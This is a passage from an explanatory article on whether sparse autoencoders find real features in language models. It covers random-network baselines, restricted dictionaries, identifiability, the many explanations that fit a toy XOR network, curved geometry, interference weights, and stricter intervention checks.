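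For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. So the test could detect a complete absence of structure, but it couldn't reliably show whether a model had been trained.

A random layer can inherit structure from the text. If the layer multiplies a vector a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ by a random matrix M, the result is x₁(Md₁) + x₂(Md₂), which is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder that finds these directions correctly identifies structure, but that structure is a property of the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with ReLUs can make their activations sparser than their inputs.

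Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that representing the structure of text helps a language model predict it. The features found in trained networks also became less tied to specific tokens in later layers, while those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find meaningful features in trained models and object only to treating the average score as proof that they do.

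The overlap isn't universal either. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one using the same kind of score, and in the smaller Pythia models the random versions scored lower. Other researchers used transformers trained on chess games, where they know the board position, and found that autoencoders recovered much more of that position from trained transformers than from random ones. Chess is a useful intermediate test because the network is trained but many of the properties it should represent are known.

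### Directions that stay near their random start

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table gives averages over three seeds for one design on Gemma-2-2B.

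| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Concept detection with one direction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the directions scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version kept near its start.

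No single restricted version matches full training on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions "match" it is too strong. Across two language models and several designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The limit of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it seems. It lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with the feature. The encoder can also still learn when each direction should be active, which is mostly what the descriptions and the concept detection measure.

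Freedom to turn doesn't fully explain the scores, though. With the limit tightened to 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, but concept detection still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. These tests are therefore too easy for a good score to validate a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

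The causal editing score is the most troubling, because interventions are supposed to be the stricter test. Researchers take the activation vector for "Paris", replace the strengths of some dictionary directions with their strengths for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. They train a mask to choose which strengths to replace. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, the edit can produce the required change by combining many that mean little individually. Success then shows that the dictionary can express the change, but not that any one direction is a feature.

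### Is there only one answer?

A method can recover the true features only if the data and the method's own rules single them out, a condition statisticians call identifiability. Without it, different training runs can give different answers. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the strengths can be ambiguous even if every run finds the same dictionary. For example, the activation vector (1.6, 0.8) is French with strength 1 plus cooking with strength 1, but also French with strength 1.6 plus dogs with strength 0.8. Both combinations use two directions and reconstruct the vector exactly.

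This ambiguity disappears if the directions that an autoencoder uses together are close enough to perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues show that it's enough to check this for combinations that occur in the data, which is feasible on a real network. They also changed the design of TopK autoencoders and got more stable results. Stability is necessary for finding the true features, since two different dictionaries can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because stable training on the colours and shapes would still return "red circle" every time.

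Several theorems give conditions under which an optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does so if the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive overlap. The paper also shows that with less sparse features, the autoencoder gives the wrong strengths when two features with opposite directions are both active and partly cancel.

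The autoencoder can't avoid that error, because the activation vector no longer contains the two separate strengths. The theorem's condition on overlaps is a more serious limit. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet it, but researchers often use dictionaries with 16 to 64 times as many directions as dimensions. If language models have that many features, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

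Other results allow different arrangements but need other assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that feature directions are nearly perpendicular, and identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, even if their number is unknown. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that sparse features can be recovered from neurons with several meanings when the features' directions meet a condition from compressed sensing. These theorems explain how autoencoders could succeed, but we would have to know a good deal about a language model's features to confirm that they meet the conditions.

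### Many explanations of one small network

The same problem affects explanations of how a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They then searched it exhaustively for explanations that pass the usual tests.

Researchers found 85 parts of a toy network that each compute XOR correctly without the rest. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates. The researchers also started from two different algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Conflicting explanations of what the network does can therefore pass a causal test perfectly.

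Some of the 159 explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, so the number overstates the disagreement. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few inputs on which the predictions of rival explanations could differ. The number of explanations fell when the network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. A language model has far more inputs and tasks, which should rule out more explanations.

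But larger networks also allow more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 parts that could each perform the task. They acknowledge that the problem could disappear in language models, but say that anyone who thinks so should demonstrate it.

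### Curved structure

The design of an autoencoder also limits what it can find. A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of directions for every input, which fits badly if one concept takes up a single dimension and another takes up five. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design builds in assumptions about how networks encode concepts, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others. In tests ranging from toy models to real activation vectors, autoencoders missed concepts when their design ignored differences in dimension, or when no flat boundary separated a concept from the rest. A design that allowed for both found concepts the others had missed.

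Sparse autoencoders represent data using straight directions, which makes curved shapes particularly difficult for them. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways that autoencoders can represent synthetic spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. They can give each point its own direction, which Goodfire calls shattering. They can also describe the whole shape with a few shared directions, as coordinates would, or use a moderate number of partly overlapping directions that each cover a region.

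For a circle of months, shattering would take 12 directions. Shared coordinates would take four, because strengths can't be negative, so each of the two axes needs a direction for each end. In real networks, Goodfire found the pattern of overlapping regions. For example, one direction responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels were reasonable, but neither showed that the directions were at opposite ends of a temperature curve.

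Goodfire therefore grouped directions by how their activity depended on each other and examined the space that each group spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, this revealed many curved shapes that no one had specified in advance. The result partly supports the use of autoencoders, which in this view provide useful fragments rather than the model's basic units. The shapes still need the same controls as individual directions, because grouping a random network's directions could also produce shapes.

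### Interference weights

Even a correct dictionary can mislead someone who uses it to read a network's computation from its weights. The connection from one feature to another depends on a dot product, and because feature directions overlap, almost every pair of features has some connection. In 2025, Anthropic used a toy model to study the resulting useless connections, called interference weights.

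The toy model of superposition is trained to copy every feature, so only the connection from each feature to itself is useful. But when five features form a pentagon, each also has connections to the other four. Someone who didn't know the task might mistake these for part of an algorithm.

In a larger network, accidental connections can outnumber real ones. For 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.036. Each feature would then have about 560 connections stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, by chance alone, and a real connection of that size couldn't be distinguished from them by size. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the two features are active on the same inputs and whether removing the connection changes the network's output.

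### Checks that separate features from artefacts

Each of the available checks can expose some artefacts but not others.

| Check | Artefact it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds give the same direction | Directions that depend on the random start | Stable mistakes, such as "red circle" |
| The score beats that of a random network | Structure that comes from the text without any learning | Learned structure that later layers ignore |
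| The score beats that of a dictionary with random directions | High scores due to the size of the dictionary | Directions that mix several features |
| An intervention has the effect predicted beforehand | Directions that the network doesn't use | Rival explanations that predict the same effect |

Interventions directly address the problem Heap and colleagues found. A random network produces no meaningful text, so no direction in it can predictably change what the text says.

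The results on causal editing show how to make interventions stricter. Researchers should change one direction, or a small group named in advance, instead of training a mask to find whatever works. They should predict both what will change and what will stay the same, then try equally large changes along random directions and along directions from a restricted autoencoder. If those work as well, the intervention doesn't support the label given to the learned direction.

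When two explanations remain, the most useful intervention is one for which they predict different results. Suppose an autoencoder yields a "red circle" feature. Moving the activation vector from red to blue along the colour axis should change only the colour in the output if the network handles colour and shape separately, but should disturb both if it treats "red circle" as a unit.
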